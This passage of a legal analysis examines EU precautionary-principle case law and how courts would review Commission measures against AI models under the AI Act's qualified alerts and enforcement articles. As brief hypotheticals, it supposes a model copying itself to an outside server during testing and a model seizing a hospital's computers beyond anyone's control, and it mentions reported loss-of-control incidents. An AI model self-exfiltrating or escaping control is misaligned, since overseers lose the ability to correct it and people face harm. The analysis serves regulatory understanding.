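Pfizer also accused the institutions of ignoring the Commission's own guidance. The most important text was the Communication on the precautionary principle, published in February 2000. It is a policy statement rather than a law, and it fills a gap because the treaty mentions the principle without defining it.

Under the Communication, the same division between scientists and politicians applies, and scientists should identify how uncertain they are at each step of their evaluation. If politicians decide to act, the measure should be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen, treat comparable situations alike, and fit with existing measures for similar risks. They should examine the likely benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. They may also decide who has to produce the missing evidence.

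The Communication came out more than a year after the ban, so it could not bind the institutions in Pfizer's case (paragraph 122). The Court nevertheless read the Communication's account of risk assessment as codifying existing law (paragraph 149). It also repeated the general rule that an institution can limit its own discretion by publishing guidelines, and that courts will check whether it has followed them (paragraph 119). The Commission lost a case over this Communication sixteen years later.

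### What later rulings added

In *Commission v Denmark* (C-192/01, 2003), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied similar rules to a national government. Denmark allowed foods with added vitamins and minerals to be sold only if Danes needed the added nutrients. The court held that an authority must first identify the harm a product might do to health, and then assess the risk comprehensively using the most reliable data available. If the studies are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, but real harm remains likely if the risk materialises, the authority may restrict the product.

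Denmark lost because it treated every vitamin and mineral the same way, regardless of how dangerous each one was. This is consistent with *Alpharma*, where the Council also acted against a group of products but had scientific evidence about a danger that the group shared.

*Afton Chemical* (C-343/09, 2010) concerned MMT, a fuel additive containing manganese. The European Parliament and the Council had capped the amount allowed in petrol, although the Commission's impact assessment had not proposed a cap. The manufacturer challenged the cap, and the Court of Justice upheld it. The Court applied the test from *Commission v Denmark* to the EU's legislators. They could weigh the scientific evidence themselves, and the Commission's impact assessment did not bind them.

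*Gowan* (C-77/09, 2010) is more useful where a science is young. The EU had allowed a fungicide called fenarimol only for certain crops and only for 18 months, because it might disrupt hormones. The United Kingdom, which was in charge of reviewing it, had favoured approval. International test guidelines for this kind of effect were still being developed, so there was no agreed method for settling the question. The Court of Justice upheld the restrictions and did not consider the concern purely hypothetical. An authority can therefore act on a danger before scientists agree on how to measure it, if there are credible grounds to suspect it.

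*Bayer CropScience v Commission* concerned neonicotinoids, insecticides that can harm bees. The Commission restricted three of them in 2013 after an assessment by the European Food Safety Authority. The manufacturers argued that the Commission should have waited for the agency to finish its new guidance on testing for risks to bees. The General Court disagreed (T-429/13, 2018), and the Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal (C-499/18 P, 2021). It held that no one can demand an exhaustive risk assessment where the science is, by definition, uncertain.

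On the same day in 2018 as its *Bayer* ruling, the General Court decided *BASF Agro v Commission* (T-584/13), about another insecticide, fipronil. This time it annulled the Commission's restrictions, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of restricting fipronil compared with those of doing nothing, although its own Communication required it to. The court left the form of the assessment largely to the Commission and did not ask for a long economic study, but it did require an assessment. It also treated this duty as an expression of the wider principle of proportionality, so the Commission probably could not avoid it by withdrawing the Communication.

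*Blaise* (C-616/17, 2019) began when French activists damaged containers of glyphosate weedkiller. At their criminal trial, they argued that the EU's pesticide law was too weak to satisfy the precautionary principle. According to *Environmental activists access EU court by breaking the law*, an account by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, the European Parliament thought a question about the approval of glyphosate would have been more relevant. The Court of Justice accepted the French court's questions anyway, because it presumes that national courts' questions about EU law are relevant.

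That allowed the Court of Justice to consider what the precautionary principle requires of the legislature, which *Fact or Fiction*, a commentary on the ruling, examines in detail. The Court held that a law on dangerous products must ensure that the authorities have enough information to assess the risks. The activists objected that companies supplied the safety studies on their own products. The Court accepted this, since the company has to show that its product is safe and should pay for the proof. But the authorities must also consider the most reliable independent research, and may not automatically give the company's studies more weight.

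Courts have also applied the ban on demanding zero risk to decisions about whether to ease or end a precautionary measure. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Case Law* (2024) that an authority cannot require proof that there is no risk before it relaxes or withdraws the measure.

### Discipline or licence?

Lawyers disagree about how far *Pfizer* restrains an authority. Segnana thinks the Court got the balance right. An authority must base its decision on scientific data that a judge can check, whether or not it follows its committee's advice. He also thinks politicians should have the last word.

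Critics think the judgment leaves authorities largely free to act as they wish. SCAN told the institutions that the Danish evidence was poor, but the Council went ahead using much of the same evidence, plus a rat study that SCAN had dismissed. If an authority can use the data in an expert opinion but reject the experts' assessment of them, it can nearly always find some science to support what it already wanted to do. Pfizer suspected the institutions of doing this. They had until the end of 1998 to respond to Sweden, which wanted such antibiotics banned across the EU, and the media had been voicing fears about resistance. The Court found nothing in the file to show that the deadline or the media coverage had driven the decision (paragraphs 206 and 207).

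The critics are right that the test gives authorities a lot of room. The courts review the steps towards a decision much more closely than the decision itself. No authority in these cases lost because it took a more pessimistic view of uncertain evidence than its experts did. Denmark lost because it had not distinguished between dangerous and harmless products, and the Commission lost over fipronil because it had skipped an assessment.

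Segnana still has the better of the argument, I think it is fair to say, on what would happen without those steps.

Without them, the Council could have relied on the Standing Committee's unpublished discussion, and Pfizer would have had no scientific reasoning to challenge. An authority may still decide badly, but it is less able to act arbitrarily if it must publish its experts' reasons and answer them with scientific reasons of its own.

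### The requirements

Together, the rulings set the following requirements for precautionary action against a product. Paragraph numbers refer to *Pfizer* unless the item names another case.

1. The authority must identify a particular harm that the product might cause, and the scientific data available at the time must support the existence of the risk. Conjecture is not enough (paragraphs 143 to 146; *Commission v Denmark*).
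2. The assessment must address both how probable the harm is and how serious it would be (paragraph 148). It does not have to prove either conclusively (paragraph 142).
3. Scientific experts must carry out the assessment before the authority acts (paragraphs 155 and 157).
4. Their advice must be excellent, independent and transparent (paragraph 159). A bare conclusion does not count as a scientific opinion: the experts must explain their reasoning (paragraphs 274 and 275).
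5. The assessment must be as thorough as the circumstances allow and use the best available data and the latest international research (paragraphs 158 and 162). Missing data can excuse gaps (paragraph 160), but an institution's organisational problems cannot (paragraph 276).
6. The authority must not automatically give the company's own studies more weight than other research (*Blaise*).
7. The assessment must tell the authority enough to judge whether the risk exceeds the level it is willing to accept, and which measures would prevent the harm (paragraphs 162 and 163). The authority sets that level itself and may not set it at zero (paragraphs 151 and 152).
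8. An authority that rejects its experts' conclusions must give reasons of at least the same scientific level (paragraph 199).
9. Where the facts are particularly complex, the authority may act without an opinion from the competent committee only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity (paragraph 270; *Alpharma*, paragraph 213).
10. The authority must weigh the consequences of acting against those of not acting (*BASF Agro*).

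## Would courts hold action against an AI model to that standard?

EU courts would probably hold action against an AI model to at least most of that standard. They would very likely expect the Commission to have competent and impartial expert evidence before restricting a model, whether they relied on the precautionary principle or on older rules about fair administration. The choice between the two matters more for how much uncertainty the Commission may leave unresolved.

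No EU court appears to have ruled on a qualified alert or on any measure against a model provider. The Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old. Any prediction of how a court would rule therefore has to be inferred from cases on other subjects, mostly medicines and chemicals.

### Precaution outside environmental law

The EU treaties mention the precautionary principle only in connection with environmental policy, which would provide little basis for acting against a chatbot. The Court of First Instance addressed this gap in *Artegodan v Commission* (T-74/00), two months after *Pfizer*. The Commission had ordered member states to withdraw several appetite suppressants, some of which had been on the market for more than 15 years. The court held that the principle is "broader in scope" than environmental policy (paragraph 183). Because the treaties require a high level of protection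 for health and consumers in everything the EU does, the court treated precaution as a general principle of EU law. The principle obliges authorities to act against "specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment" and to put those interests before economic ones (paragraph 184). The General Court has since repeated this definition, including in *Bayer CropScience*.

The AI Act seems to fall within it. The Council of the European Union says the Act is meant to promote innovation while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's *Recital 110*, on the Future of Life Institute's site, gives major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors as examples of systemic risk. A model that helped an amateur make a nerve agent would threaten health at least as directly as an antibiotic in pig feed.

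*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on states' duty to regulate AI under international law, also applies these cases to AI. It relies on *Monsanto* (C-236/01, 2003), where the Court of Justice used the same test for inconclusive studies as in *Commission v Denmark*. The article concludes that the precautionary principle would help states justify restrictions on AI products that could do irreversible damage. A provider in court would cite the same cases for the conditions they place on such restrictions, and the Commission could hardly use the cases to justify a restriction while rejecting those conditions.

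The Commission lost *Artegodan*. To withdraw a medicine, it needed "solid and convincing evidence" that reasonably raised doubts about the product, even if the evidence did not settle the matter (paragraph 192). In 1996 its advisory committee had accepted an average weight loss of 2 to 5 kg after short treatment as proof that the drugs worked. In 1999 it decided from the same data that the drugs did not work, because doctors now agreed that only long-term weight loss counted. The court held that a new consensus without new data could not justify the withdrawal (paragraph 211).

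The judgment has a weakness as a precedent because the court had already found that the Commission had no power to adopt the decisions, and its reasoning on precaution was an additional ground for annulling them. When the Commission appealed, the European Court of Justice decided the case on the lack of power (*Case C-39/03 P*, 2003).

### What the Act leaves out

The Act's provisions on general-purpose models do not mention the precautionary principle. EU legislators have named it in other laws when they wanted it to apply. As Szawlowska notes in *Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Regulation*, the EU's 2002 food law expressly introduced the principle and also set up an independent authority to give scientific advice. One could infer that legislators wanted something different for the AI Act.

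Article 93 also sets its own tests for action against a provider, such as "serious and substantiated concern" for mitigation measures. On this view, the legislature has decided how much evidence the Commission needs, and a court should apply those tests as written.

Neither point is very strong after *Artegodan*. The medicines directive in that case also had its own grounds for withdrawal, such as harmfulness in normal use, and they did not mention precaution, but the court read the precautionary principle into them (paragraphs 172 to 174). In practice, a judge would probably look for much the same material under "serious and substantiated concern" as under "solid and convincing evidence". The principle would make the most difference when the Commission wanted a model withdrawn, because the wording of Article 93 requires less evidence for withdrawal.

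A drug company must prove that its product is safe and effective before selling it, so the court presumed that an approved drug's benefits outweighed its risks until solid evidence suggested otherwise (paragraph 195). No authority approves a general-purpose AI model before release, so its provider has not earned the same presumption. A court might therefore not require the Commission to find new data before changing its mind about a model, though the Commission would still have to justify its decision.

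The harder objection is that some of the Act's systemic risks, such as damage to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content, are unlike any harm in the precaution cases. According to European Sources Online's *The precautionary principle, April 2000* (2000), the Commission's Communication on precaution covers dangers to the environment and to human, animal or plant health, and *Artegodan* adds safety to that list.

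If the Commission restricted a model because it could flood an election campaign with persuasive lies, experts could estimate how many voters the model might reach and how far it might shift their opinions. But when the harm to an election becomes serious is partly a political question, so assessing the risk would be harder to separate from managing it than with a toxic chemical. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty about systemic risk into the law, as a "flexible yet uncertain legal category", rather than resolving it. A court might have to decide separately for each type of harm whether the precaution cases apply.

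The court could extend them. *Artegodan* derived the principle from interests that the treaties protect across all EU policies, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also binds the institutions in all their work. But *Artegodan* gave health precedence over economic interests. In the election case, users could invoke freedom of expression, which is itself a fundamental right, and it is far from clear that precaution should override it.

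Loss of control looks easier to classify. If a model broke into a hospital's computers and nobody could stop it, the danger would be to health and safety, whatever the technical cause.

### The Japanese microscope

A court could avoid the argument by relying on a customs case that did not concern health. Between 1979 and 1981 the Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese electron microscope for its chemistry, biology and geology departments. EU law exempted scientific instruments from customs duty unless a European company made an equivalent. The Commission, following the opinion of a group of experts, decided that a Philips microscope was equivalent, and the university was billed DM 31,110 in duty.

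In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the European Court of Justice declared a Commission decision invalid. The Court accepted that the Commission needs room for judgment on complex technical questions, but held that this makes procedural guarantees even more important (paragraphs 13 and 14). The Commission must examine "carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects of the individual case", hear the person affected and give adequate reasons.

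The Commission had done none of these things properly. It admitted that it always followed the expert group because it had no other information about the instruments (paragraph 21). Nothing showed that the group's members knew about chemistry, biology or geography, or that they had asked anyone who did (paragraph 22). The university knew better than anyone what it needed the microscope for, but it had no chance to explain this to the group (paragraphs 23 to 25). The Commission had copied the wording of its reasons from an earlier decision (paragraph 27).

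These duties apply to all complex technical decisions, so they would cover decisions about a model that threatened elections as well as one that threatened health. If the Commission relied on the scientific panel's view that a model could help design a pathogen, a court could ask, without ruling on precaution, whether the people behind that view understood both biology and machine learning.

Proportionality, another general principle of EU law, supports the same conclusion. A measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to its benefits. A judge cannot tell whether the Commission needed to withdraw a model without knowing how serious the danger was and whether a safeguard would have dealt with it. Someone with technical knowledge has to answer both questions.

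In *Pfizer*, the court relied on the microscope case. It cited the duty of careful and impartial examination and presented excellent, independent and transparent scientific advice as a guarantee of the same kind (paragraphs 171 and 172). Because that duty started in customs law, a lawyer who argued that *Pfizer* matters only for precaution would have to explain why the duty should not apply to AI.

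Still, unlike *Pfizer*, the microscope case does not require the authority to publish its experts' advice, or to match their scientific level when it disagrees with them. It also gives no rule for acting on incomplete evidence. The Court held that the authorities could refuse the customs exemption only if their investigation had established "for certain" that an equivalent instrument existed (paragraph 19). A court would hardly demand certainty under the AI Act, whose definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm. But without the precautionary principle, the Commission would have to rely on the Act's own wording for permission to act under uncertainty, and providers would dispute that wording.

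The Commission therefore has good reason to want the precaution cases to apply, even though they make demands on it.

### Making a law and applying it

A provider could challenge the AI Act itself, for example by arguing that the threshold of 10^25 operations has no scientific basis. It would probably lose, because EU courts allow the legislature broad discretion over political, economic and scientific choices. In *Afton Chemical*, the maker of the fuel additive MMT lost such a challenge to EU legislation.

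An order to withdraw one company's model is a different kind of act, because the Commission would be applying the legislature's criteria to the facts about a single product. The Commission has wide discretion where the assessment is complex, and courts look only for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of that discretion (*Artegodan*, paragraph 201). But its reasons must be about that model. Evidence that highly capable models in general are dangerous might justify a law, but it would rarely justify an order against a provider whose model had never shown the dangerous capability.

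*Artegodan* is a closer guide than *Pfizer* to a dispute under Article 93, because the Commission had acted against particular products under existing legislation, on the advice of a scientific committee. The virginiamycin ban challenged in *Pfizer* was a Council regulation.

### How closely judges read the science

Judges review the experts' procedure and reasoning, not whether their conclusions are right. In *Artegodan*, the court said it could review only whether the scientific committee had worked properly, whether its opinion was internally consistent, and whether its reasons showed a "comprehensible link" between the findings and the conclusions (paragraph 200). The committee also had to explain any significant departure from the expert opinions that the companies had supplied, and this duty was especially strict where the science was uncertain. If applied to AI, this duty would require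 the Commission's experts to respond to the provider's own safety evaluations.

An expert committee's mistake can still lead the courts to annul a whole decision, as happened with titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paints, medicines and toys. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), France proposed in 2016 that the EU classify the substance as a carcinogen when inhaled. The European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment agreed that a classification was justified. In 2019 the Commission classified certain powders as suspected carcinogens, and companies that made or used them sued.

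The dispute centred on one animal study, in which titanium dioxide had caused lung tumours. The companies said the animals' lungs might have been so full of dust that the result proved nothing about titanium dioxide itself. The committee had calculated how full the lungs were from the density of individual particles. But very small particles clump together, and the clumps take up more space, so the lungs may have been fuller than the committee thought. The General Court accepted this criticism in November 2022 and annulled the classification (T-279/20).

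France and the Commission appealed, arguing that the General Court had exceeded the limits of judicial review, as Bergeson and Hutton (2025) report in *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*. Advocate General Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, recommended overturning the annulment, according to Mondaq's *Titanium Dioxide*. In August 2025 the Court of Justice agreed that the General Court had gone too far (C-71/23 P and C-82/23 P), because whether the committee had used a suitable density was a scientific question that judges should not decide. It still upheld the annulment, because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the study.

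Formally, judges may fault experts for overlooking something but not for weighing it badly. This distinction is less clear than it seems, because a judge who faults a committee for ignoring clumping has already accepted the scientific view that clumping matters. A company that disagrees with the experts therefore does better in court if it presents the disagreement as a list of things they overlooked.

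Suppose the Commission restricts a model mainly because it copied itself to an outside server in a test, and the provider replies that the testers' instructions could be read as permission to do so. If the experts had considered that reading and explained why it did not change their conclusion, a court would probably defer to their judgment. If they had not mentioned it, the court could annul the restriction without forming any view about AI.

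In the medicines and chemicals cases, the legislation gave an expert committee's opinion a formal place in the procedure, and *Artegodan* held that an unlawful opinion made the Commission's decision unlawful too (paragraph 197). The AI Act does not require the Commission to obtain the panel's opinion before using Article 93. A faulty alert would therefore not necessarily invalidate a measure based on a sound later evaluation, but it probably would if the Commission had added little to the alert.

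Courts do not always side with industry in these disputes. In July 2025 the General Court upheld the chemicals agency's decision to identify melamine as a substance of very high concern, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court confirms ECHA’s decision identifying melamine*.

### What a provider may see and say

Many challenges would concern procedure before they reached the science. Article 94 gives providers the right to comment on a measure, and providers that face a fine have further rights under the Commission's own rules on proceedings. Those rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

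Under those rules, which the European Commission adopted in July, a provider can answer the preliminary findings in up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. It receives every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the file without redactions if they agree not to share the contents with the provider.

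The right of access does not cover the scientific panel's internal documents and correspondence. This protects frank discussion among the experts, but it could cause problems if the Commission relied on an alert and treated the reasoning behind it as internal. Under the microscope case, the Commission must let a company comment, where necessary, on the documents the Commission took into account. A court would probably expect the Commission either to disclose the material it relied on or to justify its decision without that material.

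A provider also gets access to the file only once the Commission sends preliminary findings in a case that may lead to a fine. The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model under Article 93 without starting such a case. The provider could then comment on the measure, but these rules would give it no right to see the evidence. It would have to rely on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone access to their own file.

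The provision on interim measures is the most contested. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, argued in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) that the draft rules went beyond the AI Act, because the Act and the market surveillance regulation allow such measures only against AI systems. It also objected that the draft gave providers no right to be heard first, and that a measure against an open-source model might be technically impossible to carry out.

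The Commission kept the power in the final text. CCIA Europe represents companies that the measures could affect, but its legal point is serious. The Act authorises the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining proceedings, and a power to keep a product off the market seems to go beyond that. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so an interim version adds little. A provider facing an urgent ban would certainly raise the issue, and the first ruling on the Act's enforcement could well be about this power rather than about science.

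### Who could sue over what

A company can ask the EU courts to annul a measure that has binding legal effects and brings about "a distinct change in his legal position", in the words of a review of the 2001 case law from the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *IBM v Commission* (60/81, 1981), IBM tried to challenge the Commission's formal statement of its objections in a competition case. The Court of Justice refused to hear the challenge because the statement was only a step towards a decision, and IBM could complain about any defects in it once the Commission had made that decision.

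A qualified alert is an even earlier step. Applied to the Act, the general rules suggest the following answers.

| Act | Could the provider challenge it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | Probably not | It leaves the provider's duties unchanged |
| Designation as a model with systemic risk | Very likely | It imposes new duties |
| Request for information | Likely, if it is binding | The provider risks a fine for refusing |
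| Decision demanding access to a model | Very likely | The provider must comply within a time limit |
| Measure under Article 93 | Very likely | The Act calls it a request, but refusing can lead to a fine |
| Interim measures | Very likely | They can keep a model off the market at once |
| Fine | Yes | The Act provides for it expressly |

A provider could still challenge the alert indirectly, by contesting a later measure and arguing that the Commission had relied on bad advice. If news of an alert leaked and customers left, the provider could claim damages, but it would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of the law.

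Courts can review fines more fully than the Commission's other measures. Under Article 101, the Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over fines and may cancel, reduce or increase them. A court can annul the other measures but cannot replace them with its own decision.

However, a provider that thinks a measure rests on poor science should not wait for the fine, because it has two months to challenge a decision addressed to it before the decision normally becomes final. Suing does not suspend the measure, so the provider would have to ask the court separately for a suspension, as Pfizer did without success.

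It is much harder to see who could challenge the AI Office for closing an alert. The Act gives the panel no right to sue, and closing the alert does not change its members' own legal position. Campaign groups would have to show that the decision affected them individually, a test that EU courts apply strictly and such groups rarely pass. Member states do not have to meet that test, but they too need an act with legal effects, and a court might well regard the closure as an internal matter. If the AI Office let its two weeks pass without a decision, a member state could perhaps sue it for failing to act, but the Office could end that case by closing the alert.

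If a company that builds on a model complains and the Commission opens proceedings, the Commission's rules require it to hear the company before closing them without a decision on a fine. The rules don't require it to hear the panel.

Courts can therefore enforce good science only when the Commission acts. If the Commission decided to ignore a well-founded alert, that decision would probably never come before a judge. Panel members could complain to the European Ombudsman, but the Ombudsman's recommendations do not bind the Commission.

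## Does a qualified alert amount to a scientific risk assessment?

A qualified alert that meets only the legal minimum does not amount to a scientific risk assessment. The panel must give reasons for suspecting a model, but it need not estimate how likely or serious the harm would be. It could write a much fuller alert, which a court might accept as an expert opinion. More often the assessment would have to come after the alert, from the AI Office or from experts appointed by the Commission, and the Act does not clearly require anyone to produce one.

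### Four stages

In EU health regulation, a scientific risk assessment has four stages. The Court of First Instance took this definition in *Alpharma* (paragraph 169) from international food standards and the Commission's policy papers. EU chemicals rules from 1993 already used almost the same stages.

The European Commission's *First Report on the Harmonisation of Risk Assessment Procedures* (2000) defined the stages for all the EU's scientific committees. Specialists had been using the vocabulary loosely, and an international project had collected as many as 23 definitions of a single term. Applied to virginiamycin, the antibiotic in *Pfizer*, the stages are as follows:

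1. Hazard identification establishes what could cause harm, and what kind of harm. Bacteria that resist virginiamycin might make some human infections untreatable.
2. Hazard characterisation measures how bad the effect is and, where possible, how it grows with the dose. Experts would ask how much resistance a given amount of the antibiotic produces in animals, and how ill people become when the related human drugs fail.
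3. Exposure assessment estimates how much of the hazard reaches people, and by what routes. Here that means the resistance passing to people through meat or contact with livestock.
4. Risk characterisation combines the other three into an estimate of how probable and how severe the harm is in a given population, including the uncertainties. The result might be a range for the number of patients harmed each year.

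The EU's feed committee, SCAN, mostly lacked the third stage of the assessment, since it wanted figures for how much resistance moved from farms to people. The Council banned the product anyway, and the Court accepted the ban because those figures did not exist. An authority may therefore act on an incomplete assessment if the science needed to complete it does not exist. Its position is weaker if the data were available and nobody looked for them.

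### What an alert can leave out

Under Article 90(3), an alert must include the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons, and anything else the panel considers relevant. How much risk assessment this involves depends on which of the two legal grounds the panel uses.

| Stage | Alert that a model poses a concrete risk | Alert that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class |
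|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Needed, because the risk must be "identifiable" | Can be missing if the alert relies on training computation |
| Hazard characterisation | Can be missing, apart from what the panel needs to explain its suspicion | Partly covered if the alert relies on tests of capabilities |
| Exposure assessment | Slight: the panel must explain why the risk exists "at Union level" | Partly covered if the alert relies on the number of users |
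| Risk characterisation | Can be missing | Can be missing |

An alert showing only that a training run had passed 10^25 operations would be valid, even though it would contain none of the four stages. It would not need them, because it concerns which rules apply to the provider, and the Commission can count operations without estimating how many people the model might harm.

The risk ground is more debatable because the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The panel therefore needs some idea of both to suspect a "concrete identifiable risk". But it needs only "reason to suspect" that the risk exists, which requires much less than an estimate of the probability.

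### An alert about cyberattacks

In the earlier example, a small company releases a model in January 2027, and outside researchers then report that it can break into corporate networks without human help. Suppose the researchers built replicas of 20 company networks running outdated software. They gave the model an internet address and told it to get in, and it took full control of seven networks.

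The panel can carry out hazard identification itself, because the researchers' records are enough for this stage. Its members can ask for the records, check that no human helped the model, and perhaps repeat the test, since the model is on sale.

Hazard characterisation requires more information. Experts would want to know whether the model can break into well-defended networks and what it can do once inside, since stealing a customer list is less serious than shutting down a hospital. They would also want to know how the success rate rises with more attempts, because the nearest equivalent to a dose is probably the computing time an attacker can afford. The provider may have tested for this before release, and unless the model is freely downloadable, only the provider can supply a version without safeguards. The AI Office can ask about the provider's internal testing in a structured dialogue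 and can demand access to the model for an evaluation. Most of the evidence for this stage would therefore come from the provider and the AI Office, with panel members helping if the Commission appointed them as testers.

Exposure depends on who can use the model and whom they could attack. EUFIC's *What are food safety risk assessments and why are they used?* explains that a hazard becomes a risk only through real-life exposure. The company knows how many customers it has, which of them can connect the model to the internet, and whether any have tried to misuse it. It probably does not know how many European firms run networks like the 20 replicas. National cybersecurity agencies and network operators know more about that, but Article 91 lets the Commission demand information only from model providers. The AI Office would have to request the company's data and rely on everyone else's cooperation.

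This stage has already caused difficulty. According to the European Commission, the AI Office had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic whether the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 had affected the EU.

Risk characterisation then requires some arithmetic. Suppose experts think that between 10 and 200 criminal groups would use the model, and that each would attack 50 networks like the replicas every year. At the measured success rate of 35%, the groups would break into between 175 and 3,500 networks a year. If they would have succeeded in 15% of those attacks without the model, the model adds between 100 and 2,000 break-ins a year.

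Even that range is too narrow, because with only 20 networks in the test, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 59%. The model could therefore add anywhere from zero to 4,400 break-ins. A larger test would narrow the estimate of the success rate, but no test of the model can show how many criminals will use it. Experts would also have to estimate the damage from each break-in before anyone could compare this risk with another.

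The Act does not say which public body should do this calculation. The company must assess its own systemic risks once the Commission has designated the model, but it has an obvious interest in the answer. Three civil society groups made a similar complaint in a November 2026 open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They said the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results.

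When the panel votes on 1 February, it has solid evidence for the first stage, one small test for the second, and little more than guesses for the other two. That is ample evidence for an alert, but it would be weak grounds for taking the model off the market.

### The alert as a trigger

The Act's wording suggests that an alert is meant to start an assessment. After receiving an alert, the Commission may use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which suggests that the panel has not already assessed it. The preamble and Article 92 also present an alert as a reason for the AI Office to investigate or evaluate a model. On this reading, the evaluation is the scientific assessment that the courts want, and the alert need not be one.

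This reading makes practical sense because a warning has to come early to be useful. If the panel had to estimate the number of criminal groups before telling the AI Office about the seven networks, the warning might arrive after the attacks.

An evaluation may not be a full risk assessment either. If the AI Office only tests the model, it will learn a lot about the hazard but very little about exposure. Article 92 is broad enough to cover more than testing, since it refers to investigating "systemic risks", but it does not list the stages an evaluation must include or require a written estimate of probability and severity.

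Article 92 also does not require outside experts. The Commission "may" appoint them, or the AI Office's own staff can do the evaluation. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. However capable these staff are, they work for the institution that will decide what to do about the model.

The Court of First Instance did not count the Standing Committee's analysis as scientific advice, but it said in *Alpharma* that such work is still useful, because an authority needs enough technical knowledge of its own to understand independent experts' advice and decide sensibly (paragraph 237). The AI Office's technical staff fit this role quite well. They are specialists rather than government delegates, so a court might give their work more weight than the Standing Committee's. But the Commission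 would be much safer relying on an evaluation by outside experts, who under Article 92 must meet the same criteria of expertise and independence as panel members.

### The alert as an expert opinion

There is no upper limit on what an alert may contain. The panel could hold hearings, obtain the provider's documents through the AI Office, work through all four stages, and send an 80-page alert with the evidence attached. Would such an alert count as the expert opinion the courts require?

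A qualified alert might amount to a scientific risk assessment. In the antibiotics cases, the Court gave more weight to a document's content than to its title. It rejected SCAN's single sentence about the rat study because SCAN had given no explanation, whereas an alert must be "duly reasoned". In *Alpharma*, the institutions relied on reports from the World Health Organization and a conference in Copenhagen, neither of which was an opinion on bacitracin zinc specifically. The Court accepted the reports as evidence because many scientific experts had been consulted and there was no reason to doubt that the reports used the best data available (paragraph 222). A detailed alert about one named model, backed by at least 31 experts, would be more directly relevant than either report.

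A majority vote to send an alert does not show that members agree on how large the risk is. The legal question before them is whether there is reason to suspect a risk, so a member who thinks a disaster has a 1% chance and one who thinks it has a 40% chance can both vote yes. If the Commission later wanted to rely on the alert's probability estimate, it could not assume that 31 experts agreed with the number. The panel could avoid this problem by voting on the conclusions themselves and recording dissenting views, as SCAN's rules required.

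The provider may also have had no chance to comment on the alert. In the case about the Japanese microscope, the Court of Justice objected that the university had been unable to explain its needs to the expert group. A provider would make the same objection to an alert drafted without its knowledge, particularly if it could have quickly explained a suspicious test result. The rules let the panel hold hearings with stakeholders but do not require it to hear the provider before voting. If the panel had not heard the provider, the Commission would have to put the alert's findings to the provider later and get an expert answer to its objections.

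A full alert could therefore be an important part of the scientific assessment, and occasionally nearly all of it. This would be most realistic where good evidence was already public and the panel had enough time. In an emergency, a short alert followed by a proper opinion would work better.

### Measures without an opinion

The Act does not guarantee that a proper opinion will follow. The European Commission's text of Article 93 does not mention the panel, so on its wording the Commission could have a model withdrawn without an evaluation or a panel opinion.

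The Panel Regulation fills a small part of this gap. If the AI Office acts on an alert, the rapporteur and two contributors appointed for the case must advise the Commission on the measure (Article 19(4)). But this rule does not apply if the case began without an alert. It also does not require the three experts to assess the risk or put their advice in writing, so they could comply by discussing in a meeting whether a software filter would work.

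Courts have sometimes read a duty to consult experts into legislation that did not clearly contain one. In *Angelopharm* (C-212/91, 1994), a cosmetics directive did not make clear whether the Commission had to consult a scientific committee. The Court of Justice held that consultation was mandatory in all cases, because it was meant to ensure that restrictions were necessary to protect health. Alpharma cited this judgment, but the Court of First Instance replied that the legislation on feed additives clearly made consultation optional (paragraph 207).

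The AI Act looks more like the feed legislation, since Article 92 provides only that the Commission "may" appoint experts, "including" from the panel. But under *Alpharma*, even where consultation is optional, an authority may skip the competent committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances. A provider would argue that the scientific panel is the competent committee for AI models, since it was set up to advise the AI Office on enforcement and the Act creates no other independent scientific body to do this.

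The Commission would answer that Article 92 lets it choose other independent experts, so it need not rely on the panel. That seems the better view. A court would probably accept a thorough evaluation by qualified outsiders in place of a panel opinion, but it would be much less likely to accept a withdrawal supported by neither.

Urgency would rarely excuse the Commission from consulting experts. On 20 March 1996, British government advisers announced a likely link between mad cow disease and a fatal human brain disease. The Commission did not have to consult its scientific committee before banning exports of British beef, but it did, and the committee made recommendations on 22 and 24 March (*Alpharma*, paragraph 225). If that committee could give useful advice within four days, the panel could probably write a short opinion on a model within a couple of weeks.

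The Commission also could not easily blame the experts for failing to answer. SCAN declined to consider Sweden's request to ban antibiotics including bacitracin zinc because it thought another committee was responsible. The Court pointed out that the Commission could have set SCAN a deadline (paragraph 216). The scientific panel's members likewise must complete assigned tasks within the time limits in their rules of procedure.

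### One office for science and policy

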